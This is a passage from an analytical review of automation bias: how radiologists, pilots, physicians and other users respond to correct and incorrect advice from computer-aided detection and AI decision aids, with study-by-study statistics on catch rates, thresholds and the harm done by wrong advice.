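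### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Unlike Dixon's students, radiologists using CAD have usually learned that the software marks most cancers but also a lot of healthy tissue. The absence of a mark can therefore seem more informative to them than a mark.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when CAD fails to mark a cancer. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. But it included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few for the analysis Alberdi's group wanted to do, so they put together a new set of 30 cancers and 30 healthy cases. The software had missed 20 of these cancers, marking only other areas on 11 and nothing on nine.

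Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set with the software's marks. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The new cases might have been harder, so the researchers gave the same set to 19 other readers without the marks.

| Cases | Right decisions with CAD | Right decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
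| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, since readers without the software recalled only 68% of the cancers. But readers with the software did much worse on the cancers it left unmarked.

Six senior readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their judgements that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the detection rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it. The researchers may have excluded too many cancers. The published percentages imply that readers without the software had recalled these six women a little under half the time, far more often than they recalled healthy women, so some of the films probably showed a usable sign of cancer.

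A bigger weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with CAD also did somewhat worse on the cancers that CAD marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that this group was less willing to recall women in general.

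Converting the percentages to the bell-curve scale used for d′ helps to separate the two explanations. In four of the five rows, the readers with CAD look stricter by about 0.3 to 0.4. For the unmarked cancers, the difference is 0.7, or 0.5 without the six that were probably invisible. A generally stricter group could account for a good part of the result, but there seems to be an additional effect for cancers the software did not mark. The software may also have caused some of the general strictness, though this design cannot show how much.

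The readers may have had a sensible reason to treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer, and Alberdi and colleagues note that doing so could be rational. In the case sets used in the trial, roughly one unmarked case in seven was a cancer. In the new set it was one in three. Alberdi's group did not tell the readers about the change and had chosen the cases to hide it. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer marks were distracting. These readers resemble the ideal user in the earlier example whose system the experimenter secretly replaced.

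They suggest two ways in which the lack of a mark could have led a reader to miss a cancer. She may have stopped searching too early and never seen it, or she may have seen something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The software's designers meant it only to direct attention, so the second case would be a use they did not intend.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal groups by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. *Patient Care*'s "For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer" reports that sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram was 63.2% without the software and 62% with it. With the software, sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 83.1% on visible lesions it had marked, but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% on those it had left unmarked.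 The radiologists also cleared slightly more of the healthy women when they used it.

These figures also show how much case difficulty can distort an estimate of reliance. With the software, the radiologists' detection rate was 53 percentage points higher for marked cancers than for unmarked ones, an accuracy slope of 0.53. Without the software, the gap between the same two groups of cancers was already 45 points. The remaining eight points are a better estimate of the marks' influence, and they imply a slope of about 0.08.

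### A moved threshold or a change in discriminability

A radiologist who is reassured when the software marks nothing will recall fewer women, both with and without cancer, as if she had raised her threshold. Most of the overall difference in the 2004 study looks like such a shift. With the software, average sensitivity was 52% and specificity 90%, for a d′ of about 1.33. Without it, they were 68% and 86%, for a d′ of about 1.55. The more detailed percentages in the table imply slightly higher specificities, which nearly eliminate the gap in d′.

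Petrick and colleagues (2008) saw changes in the opposite direction in CT colonography, a scan of the bowel that radiologists search for polyps. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose and their specificity fell by similar amounts. Equal changes in percentage points can mean three different things, depending on a radiologist's initial sensitivity and specificity, so this result doesn't by itself show that the software merely lowered their threshold. The radiologists in this table are invented, and each gains ten points of sensitivity and loses ten of specificity.

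| Reader | Sensitivity and specificity alone | With CAD | d′ alone | d′ with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about recalling | 60% and 95% | 70% and 85% | 1.90 | 1.56 |
| Balanced | 75% and 85% | 85% and 75% | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Quick to recall | 85% and 70% | 95% and 60% | 1.56 | 1.90 |

Only the balanced reader has simply moved her threshold. The cautious reader has become worse at separating the two groups, because she could have gained the same ten points of sensitivity with a smaller loss of specificity by lowering her own threshold. The third reader has become better at separating them.

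The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, which real data may not fit. Researchers can avoid this assumption with ROC analysis, the threshold-free method that Zheng's group used. Readers rate how suspicious each case is, and researchers then calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 meaning chance.

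In the conference abstract *An Observer Performance Study*, Haider, Summers and colleagues (2005) reported that CAD raised the AUC of every radiologist who read the bowel scans, as well as their sensitivity. The higher AUC is evidence of better discrimination. However, the radiologists used the software for a second look after reading each scan alone, which added an average of 2.8 minutes to the original 4.6. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from looking twice.

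The CAD studies that Goddard reviewed are similarly mixed. Inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity and specificity in Zheng's experiment and three others. Moberg found higher specificity with no change in sensitivity, and Petrick found that one rose as the other fell. Counting studies for and against automation bias would treat these results as conflicting, even though the software made different errors and the readers started from different thresholds.

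In ordinary practice, the main change with CAD seems to have been more recalls. In a study summarised in NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after seven American screening sites adopted CAD, or about 30 more unnecessary recalls per 1,000 healthy women. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, also in NEJM Clinician, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. Neither study assigned the software to sites at random, so other changes at those sites may have contributed.

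These results seem to contradict the experiments by Alberdi and Taplin, where readers with CAD were, if anything, less likely to recall healthy women. The two sets of results are compatible if marks make readers more suspicious and the absence of marks makes them less so. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, found signs of both effects when they analysed readers' notes on individual areas of the breast from the British trial. As AuntMinnieEurope reported, readers were more likely to recall a woman with CAD than without it when the software had marked an area with no cancer. The group had earlier found that the absence of marks made recall less likely, whether or not the woman had cancer. The overall effect on recalls then depends partly on how many images have marks. In the 2004 experiment, 27 of the 60 cases had none, many more than in the trial.

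At the meeting where Alberdi presented the later analysis, a radiologist in the audience objected to calling it a side effect when marks make readers more suspicious. "That is exactly what CAD is for," he said. He has a point, since a true mark ought to raise suspicion at least a little, but harm comes when readers give marks more weight than their track record supports.

### Telling users which errors to expect

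If users respond differently to misses and false alarms, telling them how a system's threshold is set might help them adjust. Knocton and colleagues tested this in their experiment on sonar images of the seabed. Seventy people, mostly students, searched for mines with an aid whose threshold changed between blocks of trials while its d′ stayed at 2.00 and its accuracy at 83%. In one block, it gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In another, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block.

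The uninformed participants said "mine" more readily when the aid gave more alarms. Their average threshold was 1.12 in the low-false-alarm block and 1.01 in the other. The informed participants' averages, 1.12 and 1.09, did not differ significantly. Knocton's team suggest that the uninformed group's shift may reflect automation bias.

The shift could also have occurred without any change in how people treated the aid. The first setting produced alarms on 45% of images and the second on 57%, so someone who responded to alarms and silences as before would say "mine" more often.

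It is also unclear whether the informed group used the aid better. By Meyer and Kuchar's rule, an alarm should cut the ratio of evidence a user requires to 0.15 of its usual value in the first setting, but only to 0.27 in the second, where more alarms are false. Silence should multiply the ratio by 4.0 in the first setting and by 7.6 in the second. An ideal user would therefore give alarms less weight and silence more weight in the second setting. These adjustments roughly cancel out in the user's overall threshold, so an ideal user and someone who ignored the aid would both be expected to keep a steady threshold. Measuring thresholds separately after alarms and after silence would have distinguished the two.

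Participants were right on 84% of images in their second block without the aid, and on 81% and 82% with it. Knowing the false-alarm rate increased their trust in the aid but did not significantly improve their detection, possibly because they received no feedback during these blocks and so could not learn how much weight to give the aid. The instructions may also have confused them. The printed script appears to say that the system may detect "fewer" mines at the higher false-alarm rate, when it actually detected more. This may be an error in the paper rather than in what participants heard.

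### Choosing the system's threshold

Designers who set detection software to give alarms readily, as they do for mine detection, count on users to reject the false ones. Whether this works depends on how users respond to the extra alarms.

The user in the earlier example whose behaviour stays the same has a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 87.5% when the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If the designer lowers the system's threshold until it detects 95% of targets, its specificity falls to about 82%, because its d′ stays the same. If the user responds to alarms and silence as before, her sensitivity rises to 90.4% and her specificity falls to 85.5%. In a screening programme with 1% prevalence, this change would lead to about one more cancer found for every 6,000 women screened, and about 120 more healthy women recalled for each additional cancer found.

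This small gain is easily lost. In the same programme, the system's false alarms rise from 99 to 177 per 1,000 women, and the share of its alarms that are correct falls from about 8% to 5%. If the user becomes slightly more sceptical and says yes to fewer than 90% of the cancers the system flags, instead of 92%, she will find fewer cancers than she did with the stricter setting.

Radiologists sometimes reject correct CAD marks. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* describes an analysis of 201 cancers from a British trial, CADET II, in which a single reader used CAD. The readers recalled 160 of the women with cancer. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 16 of the cases they did not recall. The researchers examined several features, including the number of marks on the image and the size and subtlety of the lesion, but found no obvious pattern in which marks the readers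 had ignored. There was therefore no clear sign that extra marks had caused the readers to dismiss the true ones, though 16 cases are too few to rule it out.

The best threshold may also differ between users. AuntMinnieEurope reported that readers who were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue on their own were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks. An audience member therefore proposed adjusting the software to the reader's skill. A lenient setting would harm a skilled reader's specificity less, though she may also need the extra marks less.

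Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe the design problem as balancing gains for some patients against harm to others. Lowering the software's threshold helps women whose faint cancers it now marks, but may harm healthy women who now get a false mark. The average accuracy of a reader using the software can stay the same even though different women benefit or are harmed.

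Studies of newer AI tools often don't establish which threshold is best. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed studies that compared radiologists' accuracy with and without AI. Such a comparison can show whether a tool helps at the setting tested, but not whether a stricter or more lenient setting would help more. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable radiologists the same AI at several thresholds, tell them about each setting, and let them use it long enough to adapt. They would also need to record separately how radiologists respond when the AI raises an alarm and when it doesn't, because a setting that looks best in the first hour may look worse once radiologists have got used to the false alarms.

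## Do users catch fewer errors when the system is more accurate?

A radiologist who gets used to good software may check its output less carefully and catch a smaller share of its errors. Her overall accuracy can still rise, because there are fewer errors to catch. Call the share of the system's wrong answers that a user overrules her *catch rate*. Then:

user accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × c

where s is the system's accuracy, a is the share of its right answers that she accepts, and c is her catch rate.

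The ideal user from the earlier calculations is right 80% of the time without the system and knows how accurate the system is. The table shows her results on 1,000 cases.

| System accuracy | System errors | Errors she catches | Catch rate | Errors she lets through | Her right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 100 | 800 |
| 70% | 300 | 190 | 63% | 110 | 827 |
| 90% | 100 | 32 | 32% | 68 | 918 |
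| 95% | 50 | 9 | 18% | 41 | 955 |

The ideal user's catch rate drops from 80% to 18% as the system becomes more accurate, although she makes the best possible use of it at every level of accuracy. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who studied 120 non-pilots in a flight simulation, define automation-induced complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, the ideal user looks more complacent as the system improves, so a falling catch rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

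A large drop in the catch rate can also do less harm than it seems. If a system improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, its errors fall from 200 to 50 per 1,000 cases. A user who caught 60% of the first system's errors let 80 through. With the second system, she would let through only 50 even if she caught none. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad. If the 50 that remain are engine failures and the 150 that disappeared were trivial, she was better off with the first system.

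### How adjustment bends the accuracy slope

For a user whose behaviour stays the same, the accuracy slope is a − c. If she adjusts to the system, a and c change too, which adds two terms:

slope = (a − c) + s × (change in a) + (1 − s) × (change in c)

where each change is per unit of system accuracy. With a better system, a user typically accepts more of the right advice, which makes the slope steeper, and catches fewer errors, which makes it shallower.

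For the ideal user the two added terms cancel out, since otherwise she could do better by moving her thresholds. The slope of her accuracy curve is therefore a − c, which is 0 when the system is 50% accurate, 0.28 at 70% and 0.66 at 90%, so the curve starts flat and gets steeper. A researcher who compared only a 50% system with a 60% one would see her gain less than a percentage point and might conclude that she ignored both systems.

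The slope can be zero if users check less when the system is more accurate. Suppose a user can look up the true answer to any case, which takes time, and copies the system when she doesn't. With a 60% accurate system, she checks 800 of 1,000 cases at random and copies the other 200, of which 120 are right, so she gets 920 right. With a 90% accurate system, she checks only 200 at random and copies 800, of which 720 are right, so she again gets 920 right. Her slope is zero, as it would be for someone who ignored the system and was right 92% of the time alone. But because she checks a quarter as many cases with the more accurate system, her catch rate falls from 80% to 20%.

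A sensible user's accuracy can even fall when the system improves. Suppose a check takes one minute and an uncorrected error takes eight minutes to repair. Checking is worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than one time in eight. If the system is 80% accurate, the user should check every case, and she will always be right. If it is 90% accurate, she should check nothing, and she will be right 90% of the time. Her accuracy drops by ten points, but the average time per case, including repairs, also drops from 1 minute to 0.8. Researchers need to record catch rates and checking as well as accuracy to distinguish these cases.

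### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected (its sensitivity), stayed low, stayed high, or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

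After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose automation had alternating reliability. But catch rates did not clearly differ between constant high and constant low reliability, the comparison that would show whether people catch fewer errors when automation is more accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stop watching a system whose performance never changes.

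Average reliability can't explain the result, because the alternating routine's average lay between the other two. The number of failures can't explain it either, because the constantly low routine failed most often. Perhaps ten minutes of poor performance made people start watching again, or they never settled into a habit. The study may have missed a moderate difference between high and low reliability, because forty people is not many for this many conditions and a highly reliable routine gives each person few failures to catch.

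When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. This suggests that people miss failures because of how they divide their attention. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

The shape-judging experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that steady exposure matters. The good avatar's errors misled students measurably more than the useless avatar's only when each session used a single avatar.

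With tracking systems, users can often choose how much of the work to hand over. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, asked people to keep the positions of several targets up to date, either manually or by assigning targets to an automatic tracker whose reliability ranged from useless to very high. People used the tracker more and performed better overall when it was more reliable. A user who tracks the difficult targets herself may catch few tracker errors because she prevents them. McFadden, Vimalachandran and Blackmore (2004), in *Factors affecting performance on target monitoring task employing an automatic tracker*, examined whether people perform with trackers much as they do with more familiar kinds of automation.

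### Less checking, and less from each check

The evidence that people check more accurate systems less is stronger than the evidence on catch rates. Schuler's meta-analysis covered 22 studies in which people did a second task at the same time. For each percentage point rise in the share of alarms that were correct, the share of alarms that people checked fell by about 0.52 points. When the system was silent, people checked 0.90 points less often for each point rise in the share of silences that were correct. These estimates are rough because only three articles reported checking after alarms and two after silence.

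With a slope of −0.52, users would catch a smaller share of errors as the system became more accurate, but they would still miss fewer errors in total. If a user checks half of all alarms when 70% of them are correct, she leaves 15 false alarms unchecked in every 100 alarms. When 90% are correct, she would check about 40% of alarms and leave 6 false alarms unchecked.

Schuler also estimated how often the system must be correct before people switch from mostly checking it to mostly following it without checking. For alarms, they switched when about 70% were correct, and for silences, when about 60% were. The figure for alarms resembles the 70% break-even claim, but it describes what users choose to do, not when a system helps them.

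People can respond strongly to small changes in reliability. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed alarms without checking about 25% less when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. A fall in the share of correct silences from only 98% to 93% produced a similar drop. Gérard and Manzey thought this was because people were especially keen to avoid omission errors. A simpler explanation may be that people responded to how many times more often the system was wrong. The share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%, so they would have reacted about equally to both.

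People's past experience with a system also matters. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and other readings. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the study. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the necessary readings made the error. People who had never experienced a failure of the aid tended to check less.

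In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the aid's failures affected people more than its record of reliable work did. This could help explain low catch rates with very accurate systems. If a single failure makes people careful for a while, users of a system that rarely fails will be less careful most of the time.

They also found that checking doesn't guarantee a catch. Some people looked at only part of the relevant information. Others saw that it contradicted the aid and discounted it, and others seem to have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. The catch rate is therefore the product of two things:

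catch rate = P(user checks | system wrong) × P(user overrules | system wrong, user checks)

Suppose a user overrules the system only after checking its advice. She checks 50% of a weak system's errors and overrules it in 80% of those checks, so she catches 40% of its errors. With a more accurate system, she still checks 50% of the errors, but because she expects to find nothing wrong, she overrules it in only 40% of those checks. Her catch rate falls to 20%, even though a record of her mouse clicks would show her checking the same share of errors.

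This is an obvious concern for automated driving. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that reliability promotes trust but may impair monitoring. A driver watches a nearly perfect system for long periods and rarely sees an error. The high workload that seemed necessary for this effect in the 1993 experiment may come from other things the driver starts doing.

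### Do users know how accurate the system is?

A user can adjust to a system's accuracy only if she has some idea what it is. Her estimates may be good in two ways, by rising and falling with the true accuracy and by being close to it. Someone who estimates 60% for a system that is 75% accurate and 75% for one that is 90% accurate gets the difference between them right but underestimates both. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both properties while varying how long people use a system and how noticeable its errors are.

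Learning from experience is slow partly because errors are rare and their number varies by chance. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reports an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0%, 5% or 10%. If those losses are percentage points, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 20 trials from two to three, but an aid that stayed at 90% would still make three or more almost a third of the time. Over 100 trials, the expected number rises from 10 to 15, and the unchanged aid would make 15 or more about 7% of the time. Even someone who recognised every error would therefore need many trials to be reasonably sure that the aid's reliability had changed.

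A drop in accuracy from 75% to 70% is harder to notice. It raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials from 25 to 30, but an aid still at 75% would make 30 or more errors about 15% of the time. Real users also miss some of the errors, so they have even less evidence of the drop.

People adjust their reliance to a system's accuracy, but unevenly. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified underwater vessels with an aid. When the aid was 75% reliable throughout, people accepted its advice more often as the experiment went on. When its reliability shifted between 55% and 95%, they increased their use slowly if a poor aid improved and cut it more sharply if a good aid got worse. In a later experiment, people given a 60% or 90% reliable aid used it too little at first and adjusted slowly.

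Users who know a system's average accuracy still don't know when it will be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether case-by-case information helps. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

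The pilots who received updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Surprisingly, they also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the pilots who had been told its overall reliability. Evidently, people don't always believe or remember a figure they are told. The better estimates may not explain the better flying, because the updates also gave pilots a reason to follow the aid on one approach and ignore it on the next, which an overall figure could not do.

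### Does disclosing accuracy help?

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested disclosure with an AI that helped people detect lies. Participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. For each transcript, participants chose the contestant they thought was telling the truth. They then saw the AI's choice and could keep their answer or switch to the AI's.

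The AI's choices were real guesses by GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts it had got right or wrong to create advisers that were 20%, 40% or 60% accurate. Random guessing would be 33% accurate. Only some participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

With the 60% adviser, participants improved significantly whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the 40% adviser, they did no better than alone, and slightly but not significantly worse if they didn't know its accuracy. With the 20% adviser, participants who didn't know its accuracy did significantly worse than they did alone, and disclosing the accuracy prevented this drop. When asked about their expectations, people said they expected the AI to be good at the task, so disclosure probably told them something new only when the adviser was poor.

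The three groups read different transcripts, so their final scores can't be compared directly. Participants working alone scored below chance on the transcripts used for the 20% adviser, but did significantly better on the other two sets. GPT-4 and the participants may have misjudged the same convincing liars. Comparing each group's final answers with its own first answers, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

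The design also limited how well a participant could do even if she knew the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right only 20% of the time and she has no idea which of the three contestants is telling the truth, the AI's choice has a 20% chance of being right and each of the other two has a 40% chance, so she should pick one of those two. But participants whose first answer matched the AI's could not switch to another contestant.

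Other studies of disclosure have had mixed results. Schuler describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people received correct or incorrect statements about a 75% reliable aid and then used it for two or four days. The statements did not affect how often people followed the aid. People may no longer have needed the statements after that much experience, whereas participants in the lie-detection experiment saw only five pieces of advice.

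The effect of disclosure probably also depends on which figure is disclosed. In Schuler's example, an aid detects 32 of 40 threats (80%) but also raises 24 false alarms in 60 safe cases, so only 32 of its 56 alarms (57%) are correct. A user deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the 57% figure. In a flight task like the 1993 one, Bagheri and Jamieson told people what share of malfunctions the automation detected. These people performed no better than those in an earlier study that gave no information. Wang and colleagues told users of a combat identification aid how often its warnings were correct, and these users relied on it more appropriately than uninformed users.

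Few people can derive the second figure from the first. In a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer that Schuler cites, 48 physicians had to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given the information as probabilities and in 46% when given it as counts of patients. Disclosure that requires users to do a calculation may fail even if they read it carefully and want to use it.

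### Should users follow advice as often as it is right?

A user who can't tell a system's good advice from its bad should always follow it if it is more accurate than she is, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time and she is right 60% of the time alone. If she never follows it, she is right 60% of the time, and each extra case on which she follows it improves her expected accuracy, up to 70% if she always does. If she instead matches her reliance to the system's accuracy, following it on a random 70% of cases and deciding alone on the rest, she is right 67% of the time (0.49 + 0.18). Matching does no harm only when she and the system are equally accurate, because then every rate of following gives the same result.

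Matching lowers the user's accuracy more in a yes-or-no task if rejecting advice means choosing the opposite answer. The user is then right when she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. If the system is right 70% of the time and she follows it 70% of the time, her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

If a user has some ability to tell good advice from bad, following it 70% of the time could produce excellent or terrible results. When 70 out of 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice are right, a user who follows exactly those 70 and reverses the rest gets everything right. A user who follows all 30 wrong answers and only 40 of the right ones gets 40 right. In both cases, the user follows 70% of the advice, which matches the system's accuracy.

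The ideal user's agreement rate in the first table doesn't match the system's accuracy either, except with the coin-flip system. She agrees with the 90% accurate system on 95% of cases and with the 70% accurate one on 75%. She ignores the 50% accurate system but still agrees with it on half of the cases, because a coin flip will match her answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question half the time. Schuler points out that people who can always see the true answer will also agree with the system exactly as often as it is right.

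Some people do follow an all-or-nothing strategy. In an early experiment by Bliss and colleagues, just under 10% of participants consistently followed or ignored alarms, following those that were 75% reliable and ignoring those that were 25% reliable. In later experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), most people responded to at least 90% of alarms in the same way when they could not check them. They ignored alarms this consistently only when half or fewer were correct. Far fewer people used an all-or-nothing strategy when they could check the alarms, which makes sense because they could find out which ones needed a response.

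Group averages can hide individual strategies. If seven people in ten followed every alarm and the other three ignored every alarm, the group's compliance would be 70%, the same as if everyone had followed 70% of the alarms to match a system that was 70% accurate.

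## How much harm does wrong advice do?

A user who catches 30% of a system's errors follows the other 70%. This share, which researchers often use to measure the harm that wrong advice does, usually overstates it, because some users would have made the same mistake without advice. Researchers can get a better estimate by comparing users who get wrong advice with a group that judges the same cases without it. They can also record each user's answer before the advice arrives and count the right answers that become wrong afterward.

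### Errors that users would have made anyway

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians questioned simulated patients while a language model followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses, which were shown to the physicians in some consultations and hidden in others. When the model's diagnosis was wrong and the physicians could see it, theirs matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they couldn't see it, they still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Counting matches only when the advice was visible would have suggested that physicians followed 57% of the wrong advice. Seeing the advice seems to account for only about 16 percentage points of that, and with so few consultations even this difference could be due to chance (P = .09).

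The overlap is unsurprising, since the model and the physician hear the same story, and a misleading story can mislead both. To separate shared errors from harm, let p be the share of users who would be wrong alone, and h the share of right answers that wrong advice turns into wrong ones. If wrong advice never helps anyone to a right answer, then:

share wrong after wrong advice = p + (1 − p) × h

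Here 0.57 = 0.40 + 0.60 × h, so h is about 0.28. The same consultations therefore give three figures:

- Physicians ended up with the model's wrong diagnosis 57% of the time.
- Seeing it raised their error rate by 16 points.
- It misled about 28% of those who would otherwise have avoided the error.

On a very hard case the first figure would be close to 100% even if nobody looked at the advice.

### The electrocardiogram experiments

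Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments to make the comparison with an unadvised group. Three concerned electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that a computer can interpret.

Hillson (1995) gave participants ten short case descriptions with ECGs, and half the participants also got computer-generated reports. Those who received a wrong report were more likely to make the same error. Tsai (2003) had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. They agreed with a wrong interpretation more often when they could see it. Southern (2009) examined how physicians read a misinterpreted ECG and what they would do for the patient. Sowan (2006) asked nurses to find errors in the administration of drug infusions for children, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

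| Experiment | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions without it | Difference in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 17.1 | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 8.3 | 1.19 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 14.7 | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 12.5 | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 11.8 | 1.26 |

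The *risk ratio* is the error rate with wrong advice divided by the error rate without it. Goddard's pooled ratio, which weights the experiments by their precision, is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This means that the error rate was 26% higher with wrong advice, not that wrong advice misled 26 people in 100. Wrong advice added about 12 wrong decisions per 100 to the 42 that people made without it, so roughly four-fifths of the errors that people made with it would probably have happened anyway.

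The risk ratio can also make a large effect look small when a task is hard. Seventy per cent of the decisions in Hillson's experiment were wrong without a report, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if every wrong report had led to an error. Harm was greatest in Southern's experiment when measured by risk ratio, but in Hillson's when measured by the difference in percentage points.

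The evidence that wrong advice did some harm is fairly good, since all four results point the same way and differ no more than chance would explain. But the interval is probably too narrow. The pooled analysis treats decisions as independent, although Tsai's 360 decisions came from only 30 physicians. Southern's totals of 112 and 98 are double the 56 and 49 residents whom Goddard mentions elsewhere, so the analysis probably counts each resident twice. Four experiments are also too few to check whether studies that found no harm went unpublished. And Sowan's comparison group had handwritten orders, so the format may have affected how many errors the nurses found.

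Wrong advice can affect what physicians do more than how they read the evidence. In Southern's experiment, 30% of the residents who saw the wrong interpretation (17 of 56) recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who didn't see it (5 of 49). This effect is larger than the one in the pooled analysis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reported that, in breast imaging, residents changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI risk estimate 19.4% of the time even when they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. Scoring only their categories would not have detected these changes.

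### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Goddard regards the right-to-wrong switch as the clearest measure of automation bias, because it leaves out users who were already wrong before the advice. In the four studies she found with similar designs, users made such a switch in 6% to 11% of cases:

- Friedman (1999) found right-to-wrong switches in 6% of cases and wrong-to-right ones in 12%.
- Westbrook (2005) found right-to-wrong switches in 7% of cases, although the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%.
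- Berner (2003) found 21 in 272 cases, or 8%.
- McKibbon (2006) found 11%.

These rates are shares of all cases in a study, so they look small next to the 54% of wrong decisions in the pooled analysis. They count cases where the system gave good information and cases where the user's first answer was already wrong, and in neither could wrong advice have replaced a right answer. In Westbrook's study, only 29 of every 100 first answers were right, and users abandoned 7 of those, or about a quarter. For 50 final answers to be right, users must also have corrected 28 of the 71 wrong first answers, or 39%. In Goddard's own prescribing simulation, harmful switches similarly made up only 5.2% of all decisions but happened about a third of the time when a doctor with a right answer received wrong advice. The rate also depends on how often the system errs, so McKibbon's 11% and Friedman's 6% don't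 show that McKibbon's physicians were more suggestible.

Wrong advice also may not have caused every switch. McKibbon's physicians chose which electronic information resources to consult, and some may have misread correct information. Goddard notes that many papers report these switches only incidentally, without a control group, so she left them out of the pooled estimate.

### Missing alerts and false alerts in electronic prescribing

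*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) compared correct advice, wrong advice and no advice in the same 120 Australian medical students, who were in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system, entering the medicines listed for each patient. Every list contained one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

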